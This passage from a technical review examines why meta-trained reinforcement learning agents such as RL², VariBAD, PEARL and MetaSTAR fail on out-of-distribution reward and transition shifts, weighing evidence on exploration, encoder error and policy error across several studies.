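All three returns are measured on the test task. $R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the return of the meta-trained agent after it has adapted, $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is that of the same network with its initial random weights, and $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is that of the same network after ordinary training on the test task alone. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained from scratch, and a score of 0 means it did no better than the untrained network.

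There were five groups of tasks:

- **Navigation.** A point starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and has to reach an unknown goal on the edge. The reward is minus the distance to the goal. The agent trains on goals in one quarter of the circle and moves to another quarter for the test, which gives 12 OOD pairs.
- **Sparse navigation.** The goals are the same, but the reward is 0 unless the agent is close to the goal.
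- **Half-cheetah speed.** The agent trains on one of the six speed bands between −3 and 3 m/s and moves to another, which gives 30 OOD pairs.
- **Speed to direction.** The half-cheetah trains on one speed band, then has to run as far as possible forwards or backwards.
- **Half-cheetah and ant.** The agent trains on running directions with one robot and has to control the other in the test.

Xiong and colleagues tested RL² and VariBAD in their usual frozen form and with gradient adaptation, which here means continuing to train every part of the agent on the test task. The average scores over the OOD pairs, with three training runs for each, were:

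| Agent | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Half-cheetah speed | Speed to direction | Half-cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², gradient adaptation | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, gradient adaptation | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

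The first four groups change only the reward function, and the frozen agents did badly on all of them. Gradient adaptation raised every score, so the networks could represent better behaviour than the frozen agents showed.

The comparison favors gradient adaptation, however. A frozen agent adapts within a few episodes, while gradient adaptation had 2 million time steps on each navigation or speed task, or 20,000 episodes of navigation and 10,000 of running. The agent trained from scratch had the same number of steps, so VariBAD's 0.99 on half-cheetah speed means that it eventually matched a network with no meta-training.

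To find out whether meta-training saved any time, Xiong and colleagues also divided the time that training from scratch took to reach its peak by the time the meta-trained agent took to reach its own. On navigation, RL² and VariBAD were slower than training from scratch for most OOD pairs. On half-cheetah speed, meta-training generally helped if the middle of the training band, $a$, was closer than 0 to the middle of the test band, $b$:

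$$|b-a|<|b|.$$

Training an agent to run at 1 to 2 m/s tended to speed up learning to run at 2 to 3 m/s, because an agent already running at about 1.5 m/s is closer to 2.5 m/s than one starting from rest. Training it to run backwards tended to slow that learning down.

### What the low scores mean

A negative score means that the agent earned less than a network with random weights, which can easily happen on navigation. If the untrained network stays near the centre, it is always about 1 unit from the goal. An agent that goes to the left-hand edge when the goal is on the right-hand edge ends up 2 units away, which doubles its penalty and gives a score of about −1.

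Ignoring travel time, an agent that always went to the middle of its training quarter would average about −0.57 over the 12 pairs, and one that always went to the training goal nearest the real goal would average about −0.05. The scores of RL² (−0.49) and VariBAD (−0.20) lie between these estimates. This is consistent with the agents staying in familiar places and receiving unfamiliar rewards there, but does not confirm it.

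Such agents would have had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Two points in the same quarter are at most 1.41 units apart, so an agent standing at a training goal never received a larger penalty in meta-training. If it stood in the middle of its quarter with the goal in the opposite one, it would receive a penalty of at least 1.85 at every step. A lack of evidence about the goal therefore cannot explain why the frozen agents failed on ordinary navigation.

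The scores near 0 on half-cheetah speed are averages that hide large differences between pairs. Suppose an untrained robot hardly moves and the target is 2.5 m/s. A robot that trained at 1 to 2 m/s and now runs at 2 m/s misses the target by 0.5 m/s instead of 2.5, for a score of about 0.8. A robot that trained at −3 to −2 m/s and runs at −2 m/s misses by 4.5 m/s and scores about −0.8. Xiong and colleagues found that the frozen agents could partly solve tasks with speeds only slightly different from those in training.

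Speed is also part of the half-cheetah's state. If the robot never ran faster than 2 m/s in meta-training, holding 2.5 m/s requires states it has not visited, so premise 1 is true of such tasks almost by definition. This does not show that the frozen agent reached those states.

Swapping the half-cheetah for the ant changes the robot's body and therefore its transitions, and frozen agents also scored about 0 on these pairs (0.00 for RL² and 0.09 for VariBAD). On half-cheetah speed, RL² had the same score and VariBAD's was only slightly lower (−0.05), so these results give little evidence that the agents are especially weak on new rewards. But swapping robots is an extreme change. The ant has more sensors and joints than the half-cheetah, and Xiong and colleagues filled the missing half-cheetah inputs with zeros. An agent moved to the ant receives numbers where it had always received zeros,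 so almost nothing about its observations is familiar. Its score on the ant is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle milder transition shifts, such as a heavier leg or a slippery floor.

### Agents that never look in the right place

Sparse navigation provides the clearest evidence of a failure that unfamiliar states don't explain. MAML scored 0.80 when the reward measured the distance to the goal and 0.00 when the reward was sparse. The goals were in the same places in both versions, so the agent had to reach the same unfamiliar positions, but it received different evidence on the way.

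The policy gradient that MAML relies on weights each action by the return that followed:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,G(\tau)\Big].$$

Gradient adaptation can't improve a policy that finds no reward, because if every episode has a return of 0, the estimated gradient is 0 and the weights do not change. Xiong and colleagues observed that MAML searched a small area in the direction of its training goals, found no reward, and had gradients of 0 for every weight throughout the test.

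They also plotted the paths of a VariBAD agent that had trained on goals to the left. When it was tested on goals to the right with its weights frozen, it followed a fixed path to the left and did not explore anywhere else. Its average score is higher on sparse navigation (0.03) than on ordinary navigation (−0.20) only because going the wrong way carries no penalty when the reward is sparse.

With gradient adaptation, VariBAD began to wander and sometimes found the goal. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to side effects of training. Updating the encoder changes the latent that the policy receives, and updating the value estimates changes the policy, even when all the rewards are 0. The movements were largely random, which may be why the scores stayed low. When the agents continued meta-training on many tasks from the new quarter, RL² reached 0.71 and VariBAD 0.79, relative to meta-training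 from scratch in that quarter. MAML stayed at about 0.

Ajay and colleagues analysed this kind of failure with a simple model. An agent explores with a fixed policy until an episode ends at the goal, and from then on it always goes back there. If an exploratory episode ends at goal $g$ with probability $d(g)$, the agent needs $1/d(g)$ episodes on average to find it. Meta-training favours the exploration policy with the shortest average search,

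$$\min_d\sum_g\frac{p(g)}{d(g)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_g d(g)=1,$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ in training. Setting the derivative with respect to each $d(g)$ equal to the same constant gives

$$d(g)=\frac{\sqrt{p(g)}}{\sum_{g'}\sqrt{p(g')}}.$$

Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and ten of them account for 99% of the training tasks while the other 90 share the remaining 1%. The best exploration policy takes about 13 episodes on average to find each common goal and about 390 to find each rare one. If training leaves out the rare goals, their $d(g)$ is 0 and the agent never finds them. In this model the agent always recognises the goal immediately on reaching it, so none of this is due to encoder error.

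Ajay and colleagues trained a simulated ant on goals up to 0.5 units from its starting point and tested it on goals up to 0.7 units away, with a reward only near the goal. RL², VariBAD and HyperX (which is designed to improve exploration during meta-training) all did worse than Ajay and colleagues' own method, which trains several policies on increasingly broad sets of imagined tasks. The gap widened as the goals moved further out. Ajay and colleagues had also fine-tuned the other three agents on the test distribution, with little effect. Gradient adaptation succeeded in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, but the amount of training may explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues used 5 million steps for sparse navigation, compared with about 100,000 for fine-tuning the ant.

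Agents can explore narrowly even without a reward shift. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that, on a sparse task where the ant looks for a goal, RL² and PEARL learned to reach only goals close to the start, even though training included more distant ones. Spiralling outwards would have been a better search. *MetaCURE* (2020) found that PEARL explored only a small region in each episode of a sparse point-robot task. An agent that searches badly on its training tasks will probably also search badly under a reward shift, and without in-distribution scores, researchers would wrongly blame the shift.

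Nor is narrow exploration inevitable for a frozen agent. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to find hidden goals while avoiding hidden obstacles, each of which carried a cost. In training, the probability of an obstacle at a given position fell exponentially with its distance $d$ from the centre, where the agent started. In the test, it rose with distance:

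$$P_{\text{train}}\propto e^{-\alpha d},\qquad P_{\text{test}}\propto e^{\alpha d}.$$

They placed the goals similarly. With the agent's weights frozen, its return rose and its costs fell from one test episode to the next, both on a 9 by 9 grid and with simulated robots. It also outperformed two methods that adapt by gradient steps, one of them based on MAML.

Moeini and colleagues call the test tasks OOD, and they prove that the overlap between the two distributions disappears as $\alpha$ grows without limit. But for any finite $\alpha$, every position has some probability of containing the goal in training. With $\alpha=1$, a corner of the grid would be about 105 times less likely to contain the goal than a cell next to the centre, but the agent would still meet such tasks over a long training run. This matters because in the model of Ajay and colleagues, the agent is slow to find goals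 that were rare in training and never finds goals that were absent. The experiment by Moeini and colleagues shows that a frozen agent can cope with a large change in how common its tasks are, but it does not test goals in positions where they never appeared in training.

### A dynamics model at higher speeds

*Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing whether a new reward leads a capable agent to unfamiliar states. Its tasks share one transition function and differ only in their rewards. The method, AdMRL, learns a model $\hat T_\phi$ of the transitions. Given a new task's reward function, it trains a policy inside this model, without any experience from the task. AdMRL is therefore not a black-box agent, and it does not have to infer the task from a context.

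AdMRL chooses its training tasks to expose the model's mistakes. Let $\psi$ be the parameters of a task, such as a target velocity, and let $\eta^*(\theta,\psi)$ be the real return of a policy with weights $\theta$. If $\hat\theta$ is the best policy according to the model, its sub-optimality gap is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\psi)=\max_\theta\eta^*(\theta,\psi)-\eta^*(\hat\theta,\psi).$$

The method alternates between improving the model on the current task and adjusting $\psi$ to increase the gap. Lin and colleagues compared it with two versions that drew tasks at random, one from a uniform distribution and the other from a Gaussian.

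For the OOD test, the ant trained on target velocities in $[-3,3]^2$ (between −3 and 3 in each of two directions) and was tested on target velocities on the boundary of $[-5,5]^2$. AdMRL had a smaller sub-optimality gap than the other two versions. Its model also had the lowest error when Lin and colleagues measured how well each model predicted real transitions collected from the OOD tasks.

This result supports premise 1 indirectly. The transition function was the same in every task, so the choice of training rewards could affect the models only through the states and actions in their training data. AdMRL tended to choose targets near the edge of the training range, where the ant has to run fast. Its model then predicted transitions from still faster tasks more accurately, probably because the randomly chosen tasks provided too little experience of fast running.

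However, the comparison tests three models on the same out-of-distribution transitions. It does not include any model's error on transitions from within the training range, so it does not establish that the new rewards made predictions worse. That would require testing a single model on transitions from both sets of tasks. Even a large increase in error would apply to an agent that already has the new reward function and tries to run at the new speed. A frozen agent that misread its rewards might never run fast enough to encounter those transitions.

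Lin and colleagues also mapped PEARL's sub-optimality gap for target velocities within $[-3,3]^2$, its training range. The gap was larger for high velocities than for low ones, so fast running was already difficult for PEARL without any shift. Some of its losses at still higher speeds may come from this difficulty rather than from unfamiliar states.

### New rewards in familiar states

Some reward shifts require no new states, as when the corridor's goal moves to a cell that the agent crossed in every training episode. Moeini and colleagues describe a larger example, in which the training goals are all on the black squares of a chessboard and the new goal is on a white square. An agent that moves one square at a time has already crossed white squares on its way to the black ones. The researchers regard this as interpolation and as an easier test than their own.

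A multi-armed bandit has only one state, so a new reward cannot take the agent into unfamiliar states. In each trial, the agent chooses one of several arms and receives a reward that depends on the arm. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a bandit with ten arms and 100 trials. The reward was more likely under the odd-numbered arms in 95% of training tasks and under the even-numbered arms in 95% of test tasks.

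RL² learned well on tasks from the training distribution but not on the altered ones, although the change of rewards introduced no unfamiliar states. The altered tasks were rare in training rather than new, since 5% of the training tasks already favoured the even arms. A frozen agent can therefore fail without encountering unfamiliar states.

A second frozen agent succeeded on the same test. Laskin and colleagues used Algorithm Distillation to train a transformer to imitate the learning histories of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms it has rarely tried. On the altered tasks, the transformer did nearly as well as UCB. This is probably because UCB tries every arm regardless of which ones usually give rewards, so the transformer learned to try the even arms too. RL² was trained to maximise its returns, which favoured neglecting them. If this is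 right, success in the bandit depends on whether training taught the agent to keep looking for rewards in unlikely places.

Premise 1 could cover actions as well as states, since pulling an even arm may have been unusual for RL². But RL² would then have failed because it didn't pull an even arm, rather than because it pulled one and processed the result incorrectly.

### Measuring where agents go

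The direct way to test premise 1 is to measure state occupancy (how often a policy visits each state) before and after a reward shift. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for a frozen meta-reinforcement-learning agent, although some come close.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) plots how much time a meta-trained agent spends on each tile of Frozen Lake. The agent visits a wide range of tiles at first, then concentrates on the paths to the nearest goal as it gains experience. The plots do not compare where the agent spends its time under familiar and shifted rewards.

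*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of a shift, such as a new reward function, from its effects, which include changes in the states an agent visits. Learning can also change which states an agent visits, even when the environment stays the same. A study therefore has to measure how often the agent visits each state instead of inferring this from the type of shift. The paper's experiments on small grids measure returns and how quickly agents recover, using ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), not meta-trained agents. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component of the environment had changed.

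A suitable measure would be the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends, in the test task $M'$, in states outside the set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{train}}$ that the agent visited in meta-training:

$$N(\pi,M')=\sum_{s\notin\mathcal{S}_{\text{train}}}d^{\pi}_{M'}(s),$$

where $d^{\pi}_{M'}(s)$ is the fraction of time steps that the policy spends in state $s$. In continuous environments, where an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, a state would count as new if it were further than some chosen distance from every training state.

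Researchers would need to measure $N$ for both an oracle trained on the test tasks and the frozen agent. If the oracle's $N$ is high, premise 1 is true of that shift. If the frozen agent's $N$ is also high, it has entered the new states, and its encoder and policy may have mishandled them. If the frozen agent's $N$ is close to 0, it has stayed in states like those from training. The VariBAD agent that kept going left is probably an example of this, although Xiong and colleagues plotted its paths without comparing them with the states from training. For half-cheetah speed, a first version of the measurement would need only the robot's speed at each time step, which is already part of its state.

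## What the encoder and the policy do with unfamiliar experience

Premise 2 is that the context encoder encodes unfamiliar experience incorrectly, or that the policy responds badly to the encoder's output. Both faults lower the return, but they need different fixes. If the policy can't make a half-cheetah run faster than 1.5 m/s whatever latent it receives, a better encoder won't make the half-cheetah hold 3 m/s.

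For an agent like PEARL, which acts on one fixed latent after exploring, the lost return divides exactly between the policy and the encoder. Let $J_M(z)$ be the frozen policy's expected return in test task $M$ when it receives latent $z$. Let $\hat z$ be the latent that the encoder outputs, and $J^*_M$ the return of the best possible policy for $M$. Then

$$J^*_M-J_M(\hat z)=\underbrace{J^*_M-\max_z J_M(z)}_{\text{policy}}+\underbrace{\max_z J_M(z)-J_M(\hat z)}_{\text{encoder}}.$$

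The policy's share of the loss is what would remain if the agent received the best possible latent. The encoder's share is the additional loss from not supplying that latent. Suppose the target speed is 2.75 m/s, the policy never exceeds 1.5 m/s, and the encoder outputs the latent for 0.5 m/s. If the robot runs at 0.5 m/s, it misses its target by 2.25 m/s. The policy accounts for 1.25 m/s of that and the encoder for 1 m/s. The encoder's share also includes losses that occur because the context held too little evidence, as when an agent never finds a sparse reward. None of the experiments below computes this split, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

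### Training on imagined tasks

Lee and Chung, who describe both faults, propose a remedy called Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM). It adds imagined tasks to meta-training, so that the agent has practised on some unfamiliar tasks before the test. In most of their experiments, training works as follows:

1. Fourteen copies of the agent each practise on a real training task. A VariBAD-style encoder and decoder learn from their experience to predict rewards.
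2. Two further copies each receive a random blend of the fourteen task latents.
3. These two act in ordinary training environments, but the decoder's predictions for the blended latent replace the real rewards.
4. All sixteen copies train one shared policy, a recurrent network like RL² with its own separate encoder.

The blended latent is

$$\hat m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{(i)}m^{(i)}_t,\qquad \alpha^{(1)},\ldots,\alpha^{(n)}\sim\beta\cdot\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\ldots,1)-\frac{\beta-1}{n},$$

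where $m^{(i)}_t$ is the latent of real task $i$. The Dirichlet distribution produces random weights that are positive and add up to 1. With $\beta=1$ the formula uses them unchanged, so every imagined task lies between real ones. With $\beta=2$ and $n=14$, the weights still add up to 1, but each can be anything from about −0.07 to 1.93, so a blend can also lie beyond the real tasks. In a test on a grid, raising $\beta$ improved returns on goals outside the training goals and reduced them on goals in between.

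The method depends on keeping the decoder from ignoring the latent. On the grid, no training task has a reward in any of the test cells, so the decoder can predict 0 there from the position alone. If it does, no blend will produce a reward in those cells. Lee and Chung therefore used dropout, randomly blanking out 70% of the position input during training so that the decoder had to rely on the latent. Without dropout, LDM did only slightly better than RL². VariBAD's ordinary decoder can take the same shortcut, in which case training does little to make its encoder represent rewards in new places.

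The main test used a 7 by 7 grid with separate goals for training and testing. The agent had four episodes of 30 steps per task. By the fourth episode, RL², VariBAD and LDM all behaved optimally on the training goals. LDM reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average, while VariBAD failed on most of them. RL² scored well on the test goals early in meta-training and then got worse, which Lee and Chung attribute to overfitting. An early policy probably also searches less selectively.

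Success on the grid depends mostly on searching in the right place, and an agent that never reaches the goal has no unfamiliar reward to misread. The MuJoCo tests are more informative about premise 2, because there the reward at every step carries evidence about the task:

- **Ant direction.** The ant trained on four directions at right angles and had to run in the four diagonal directions between them.
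- **Ant goal.** Training goals were less than 1 unit or between 2.5 and 3 units from the start, and test goals were 1.75 units away.
- **Half-cheetah speed.** Training speeds were from 0 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5 m/s. The five test speeds ran from 0.75 to 2.75 m/s.

LDM outscored every other agent that had not trained on the test tasks, including RL², VariBAD, PEARL and two gradient-based methods. An oracle version of VariBAD, trained on all the tasks, did best on all three. The ordinary VariBAD has the same architecture but did badly, so its failure came from the tasks it had trained on.

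These failures did not require new speeds or positions. Lee and Chung point out that a half-cheetah accelerating to 3 m/s passes through every test speed, and that an ant heading for a distant goal crosses the ring where the test goals lie. The agents had never learned to interpret the new rewards at those speeds and positions, or to stay there.

To see whether the encoder or the policy was at fault, they plotted the latents from LDM's VariBAD-style encoder for 45 goals on the grid and 48 for the ant. The latents of unfamiliar goals fell between those of the inner and outer training goals, as they would with a good encoder. They conclude that this encoder generalised and that the policy was the weaker part.

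The plots support this only for an encoder whose decoder was trained with dropout. The policy had its own encoder and never used that one's output to choose actions. The imagined tasks also trained the policy and its encoder together, so we can't tell from LDM's higher scores which of the two it fixed. For grid goals that the agent never reached, the latent could only record where the goal was not.

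### Acting on the nearest known task

There is a rival account in which the encoder works as well as its training allows and the policy does exactly what it learned. The harm comes from the prior. Suppose a perfect Bayesian agent gives the true task $M'$ a prior probability of zero. For two training tasks $A$ and $B$, its beliefs after $t$ steps satisfy

$$\log\frac{b_t(A)}{b_t(B)}=\log\frac{b_0(A)}{b_0(B)}+\sum_{i<t}\log\frac{p(r_i,s_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,A)}{p(r_i,s_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,B)}.$$

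The expected value of each term in the sum is $\mathrm{KL}(M'\|B)-\mathrm{KL}(M'\|A)$ for that state and action. If $A$ predicts the agent's experience better on average, the odds in its favour grow without limit. If there is enough noise to keep the divergences finite, an agent that keeps behaving the same way becomes certain of whichever training task best predicts what it observes.

The cost of this mistake is a different quantity,

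$$J^*_{M'}-J_{M'}(\pi^*_A),$$

which is the return lost in $M'$ by following the best policy for $A$. If $M'$ is a slightly heavier robot than any in training, the policy for the heaviest training robot may still walk well. If $M'$ has a goal on the other side of the room, the policy for the nearest training goal may earn nothing. In this account reward shifts can do more harm than transition shifts without any unfamiliar states.

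The training task that predicts rewards best need not be the one most like the test task. For example, suppose a half-cheetah robot trained on target speeds from 0 to 1.5 m/s is given a target of 3 m/s, and its reward is minus the gap between its speed and the target, plus Gaussian noise. At rest it earns about −3. A target of 1.5 predicts −1.5, the closest of any training target, so the robot speeds up to 1.5 m/s. There it earns about −1.5, which is exactly what a target of 0 predicts. Each step at this speed favors a target of 0 by 2.25 in squared error, while each step at rest favors a target of 1.5 by 6.75, so three steps at 1.5 m/s cancel one at rest. If the robot keeps running, the evidence will eventually favor standing still, the training task furthest from the test task.

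Real encoders perform Bayesian inference imperfectly and can output latents that match no training task. Still, some results fit the account's prediction that modest changes of mass do little harm. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, a one-legged hopper scored 566 on masses from the training range and 583 on masses beyond it. The hopper's scores could also mean that one way of hopping suits every mass, so the agent never needed an accurate estimate of the mass. A two-legged walker's score dropped from 578 to 474 when friction was outside its training range.

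### Changing the context but not the task

Offline meta-reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test of the encoder. Here the agent trains on stored data, which other policies, called behaviour policies, collected in each training task. Researchers can then keep the test task the same and change only the policy that supplies the context. For one task $M$ and two policies $\pi$ and $\beta$, the ratio of trajectory probabilities becomes

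$$\log\frac{p^{\pi}_M(\tau)}{p^{\beta}_M(\tau)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi(a_t|h_t)}{\beta(a_t|h_t)}.$$

The action terms cancelled when the same agent met two different tasks, but here the task is the same and the behaviour differs, so the transition and reward terms cancel instead. If the return drops, the encoder has either misread a familiar task or received less evidence about it. Researchers call this change in the context "context shift".

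In *On Context Distribution Shift in Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta RL*, Zhao, Zhou and Liu (2023) tested a point robot that has to reach a goal. They drew five goals and gave the agent five contexts for each, collected by policies of low, medium or high quality. Although the goals stayed the same, performance fell sharply when the context came from policies unlike those that had supplied the training data. They warn that an encoder trained only on expert data may not handle contexts from less skilled policies.

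One reason is that the encoder can take a shortcut. In a typical offline data set, the behaviour policy for each task has already learned that task, so the robot's path gives away the goal. The encoder can identify the task from where the robot went, without using the rewards. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, express this with a formula from an earlier method called UNICORN. The information that the latent $Z$ carries about the context $X$ has two parts:

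$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;\,r,s'\,|\,s,a)+I(Z;\,s,a).$$

The term $I(Z;r,s'|s,a)$ measures the information in $Z$ about how the task responds to the agent's actions, and this information stays useful when the behaviour changes. $Z$ may also contain information about which states the behaviour policy visited and which actions it took, measured by $I(Z;s,a)$, which may mislead the agent when another policy collects the context.

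An experiment by Qian and colleagues provides good evidence of the shortcut. They removed the rewards from the encoder's input in tasks where a point robot has a hidden goal on a half-circle. Only the reward function differs between these tasks, so the encoder had to tell them apart from the robot's own behaviour. The agent did almost as well as before when its context came from stored data, but substantially worse when it had to collect the context itself.

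Several methods try to remove the shortcut. CSRO (2023) penalises an estimate of how much the latent reveals about states and actions. It also begins each test with random exploration, so that an early wrong guess about the task does not bias the evidence it collects. ER-TRL (2025) uses entropy regularisation to try to weaken the link between the latent and the behaviour policy.

Qian and colleagues propose MetaSTAR, which trains the encoder as part of a world model, a transformer that predicts how a compressed version of the state and reward will change. Another loss, taken from the earlier method FOCAL, pulls latents from the same task together and pushes those from different tasks apart. The policy learns partly from experience that the world model generates, and MetaSTAR penalizes the estimated value of actions that the stored data do not support.

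They tested each method in two ways on the same tasks. In the offline test the context came from stored data for the test task, and in the online test the agent collected its own. The table gives the offline return followed by the online return, averaged over three training runs:

| Environment | What varies | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant direction | Rewards | 194 → 115 | 141 → 109 | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
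| Point robot, sparse reward | Rewards | 28 → 5 | 13 → 4 | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |
| Half-cheetah speed | Rewards | −36 → −57 | −38 → −57 | −32 → −56 | −33 → −60 |
| Half-cheetah speed, sparse reward | Rewards | 242 → 196 | 169 → 137 | 238 → 212 | 296 → 260 |
| Hopper, mass and friction | Transitions | 253 → 245 | 236 → 242 | 296 → 289 | 276 → 279 |
| Walker, mass and friction | Transitions | 116 → 84 | 28 → 54 | 103 → 117 | 140 → 139 |

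Where rewards varied, every method lost at least a tenth of its return, except MetaSTAR on ant direction. Where transitions varied, the differences were small or went in both directions, even though mass and friction ranged from about 0.3 to 3.4 times their normal values. In sparse-reward versions of the hopper and walker tasks, none of the four methods lost more than 5%. All these test tasks came from the training distribution, so the asymmetry appeared without any shift in rewards or transitions.

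There are at least three possible reasons for the difference. The encoder may rely more on the shortcut when goals differ, because the behaviour policies then go to different places, whereas every hopper moves forwards. A random explorer may also collect little evidence about a goal, especially when the reward is sparse. Or the encoder may be just as wrong about the hopper's mass as it is about a goal, but with less effect on how well it hops. The returns alone can't separate these explanations.

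CSRO lost a smaller share of its return than FOCAL on ant direction (23% against 41%), as its designers intended. But its offline score was lower than FOCAL's, and its online score was no better. MetaSTAR's small loss on the same task is more impressive because it also had the highest offline score.

Qian and colleagues support their method with a theorem. If the world model's prediction loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the latents that two behaviour policies produce in one task differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in total variation distance. The proof assumes that accurate predictions also make the latents consistent, which is much of what needs to be proved. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, and training stops pushing the loss down once it falls below 1.

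### New goals for offline agents

Qian and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution (OOD) goals, with contexts that the agents collected themselves. The results allow a rough check of the nearest-task account. The half-cheetah trained on speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s and had to run at speeds up to 0.5 m/s outside this range. An agent that held the nearest training speed would miss by 0.25 m/s on average and lose 50 points over 200 steps. MetaSTAR's score dropped by 54 points, from −53 to −107, and UNICORN's by 42, both close to the predicted 50.

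The ant results do not fit this pattern, because the agents did much worse than they would have by settling on the nearest known task. The ant trained on directions covering three quarters of the circle and was tested on the rest, so an agent that ran in the nearest training direction would have kept about 90% of its reward for running. MetaSTAR's score fell from 269 on familiar directions to 59 on unfamiliar ones. FOCAL, CSRO, UNICORN and a fifth method, CORRO, scored between 75 and 200 on familiar directions and about zero or below on unfamiliar ones. This is some of the best evidence for premise 2.

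The shape of the latent space might explain the failure. Suppose an encoder represents direction as a single number from 45 to 315 degrees, with the missing quarter centred on 0. A target of 0 degrees lies midway between the two ends of the training range, and an encoder that averaged those ends would output 180 degrees, sending the ant in the opposite direction. Qian and colleagues did not report latents for these tests, so this is only a possibility, and the policy may be the cause instead.

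The collapse does not affect every frozen agent. Meta-DT, the imitation-trained agent with a separate encoder, kept its full score on a missing quarter of the same size. It also trained on stored data, so offline training alone does not explain the collapse.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* tries to measure how much of an agent's error comes from inferring the task. Its method trains the encoder together with a model that predicts several steps ahead in a compressed state space. The paper proves that the model's estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most

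$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P,$$

where $\epsilon^R$ and $\epsilon^P$ are the errors in predicted rewards and transitions, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Each error is a sum of three parts, which come from compressing the state, from the model itself and from inferring the task.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the formula multiplies reward errors by 100 and transition errors by 9,900. A transition error can make the model predict the wrong states and therefore misestimate every later reward. If anything, this worst case suggests that transition errors are more dangerous, although the two errors are in different units.

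In most of the paper's experiments, task inference was the largest source of error, which supports the emphasis on the encoder. However, the measurements covered only next-state predictions on transitions used in training, so they do not show how the error grows in an unfamiliar task, or whether it grows faster when the rewards change.

### From offline agents to online ones

The offline results show that an encoder can fail in a familiar task just because a different policy collected its context. They apply less to agents such as RL² and VariBAD, which collect their own contexts in both meta-training and testing. In a training task, such an agent's contexts follow the distribution it learned from, so there is no context shift. In an unfamiliar task, the agent still chooses actions by the same rule, and its contexts are new only because the rewards or transitions have changed.

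Online training also makes the shortcut less useful. An agent that doesn't yet know where the goal is can't start by walking towards it, so its early behaviour doesn't reveal the goal. PEARL is an intermediate case, since it learns online but adapts worse when its training contexts include old data.

Offline policies can also fail because the critic overrates actions that are missing from the stored data, a problem that online policies mostly avoid. When Qian and colleagues removed MetaSTAR's penalty on such actions, its scores fell in many of their environments. Some of an offline agent's apparent mistakes in identifying the context may therefore come from a policy that has learned to take bad actions.

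### One latent for two kinds of change

Another explanation is that these agents use one latent for everything that can vary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *MetaCARD* that agents like PEARL mix information about rewards and dynamics in the latent, so they struggle to tell which has changed. If a robot earns less reward than usual, for example, its target may have moved or its body may have become heavier. The encoder could tell which from the next states in the context, but only if it has learned to separate evidence about rewards from evidence about dynamics.

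MetaCARD writes the reward as a product of two learned vectors,

$$r(s,a,s',z)=\phi(s,a,s',z)^{\top}w(z),$$

in which $\phi$ is meant to describe the dynamics and $w$ how much each feature is worth. The action-value then splits in the same way, into $\psi(s,a,z)^{\top}w(z)$, where $\psi$ is the discounted sum of future features. The errors in both parts also help to train the encoder.

The separation is less complete than it appears. Both vectors depend on the same latent $z$, and for any invertible matrix $A$

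$$(A^{\top}\phi)^{\top}(A^{-1}w)=\phi^{\top}w.$$

Many pairs of vectors therefore give the same rewards. Since $A$ may vary with $z$, a change of goal could appear in $\phi$ instead of $w$. MetaCARD also trains $\phi$ to help predict actions and the next state's features, which restricts this freedom but does not remove it.

On eight families of Meta-World tasks, MetaCARD succeeded in 97% of test attempts on average, compared with 86% for PEARL and 81% for VariBAD. But only the goals varied within each family, so these results don't show whether an agent confuses reward changes with transition changes. Two half-cheetah families are more relevant because the running direction varied together with the robot's mass or damping. MetaCARD adapted more efficiently than the other agents on these, and VariBAD struggled even though it predicts rewards and next states separately. None of these experiments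 tested the agents on out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks.

An ablation also casts some doubt on the explanation. When Wang and colleagues stopped using the errors in $\phi$, $w$ and $\psi$ to train the encoder, MetaCARD did worse but still beat PEARL in most environments, so much of its advantage apparently came from the critic and the policy.

Their plots of latents suggest that an encoder shouldn't be judged by how tidy its output looks. On a tap-closing task, PEARL's latents for different goals overlapped, yet it succeeded 99.9% of the time. CCM, a method trained to separate tasks, produced clearly distinct latents but succeeded only 53% of the time. A policy may be able to use latents that look muddled in two dimensions, or fail with ones that look clear. The same caution applies to the plots Lee and Chung use to defend LDM's encoder.

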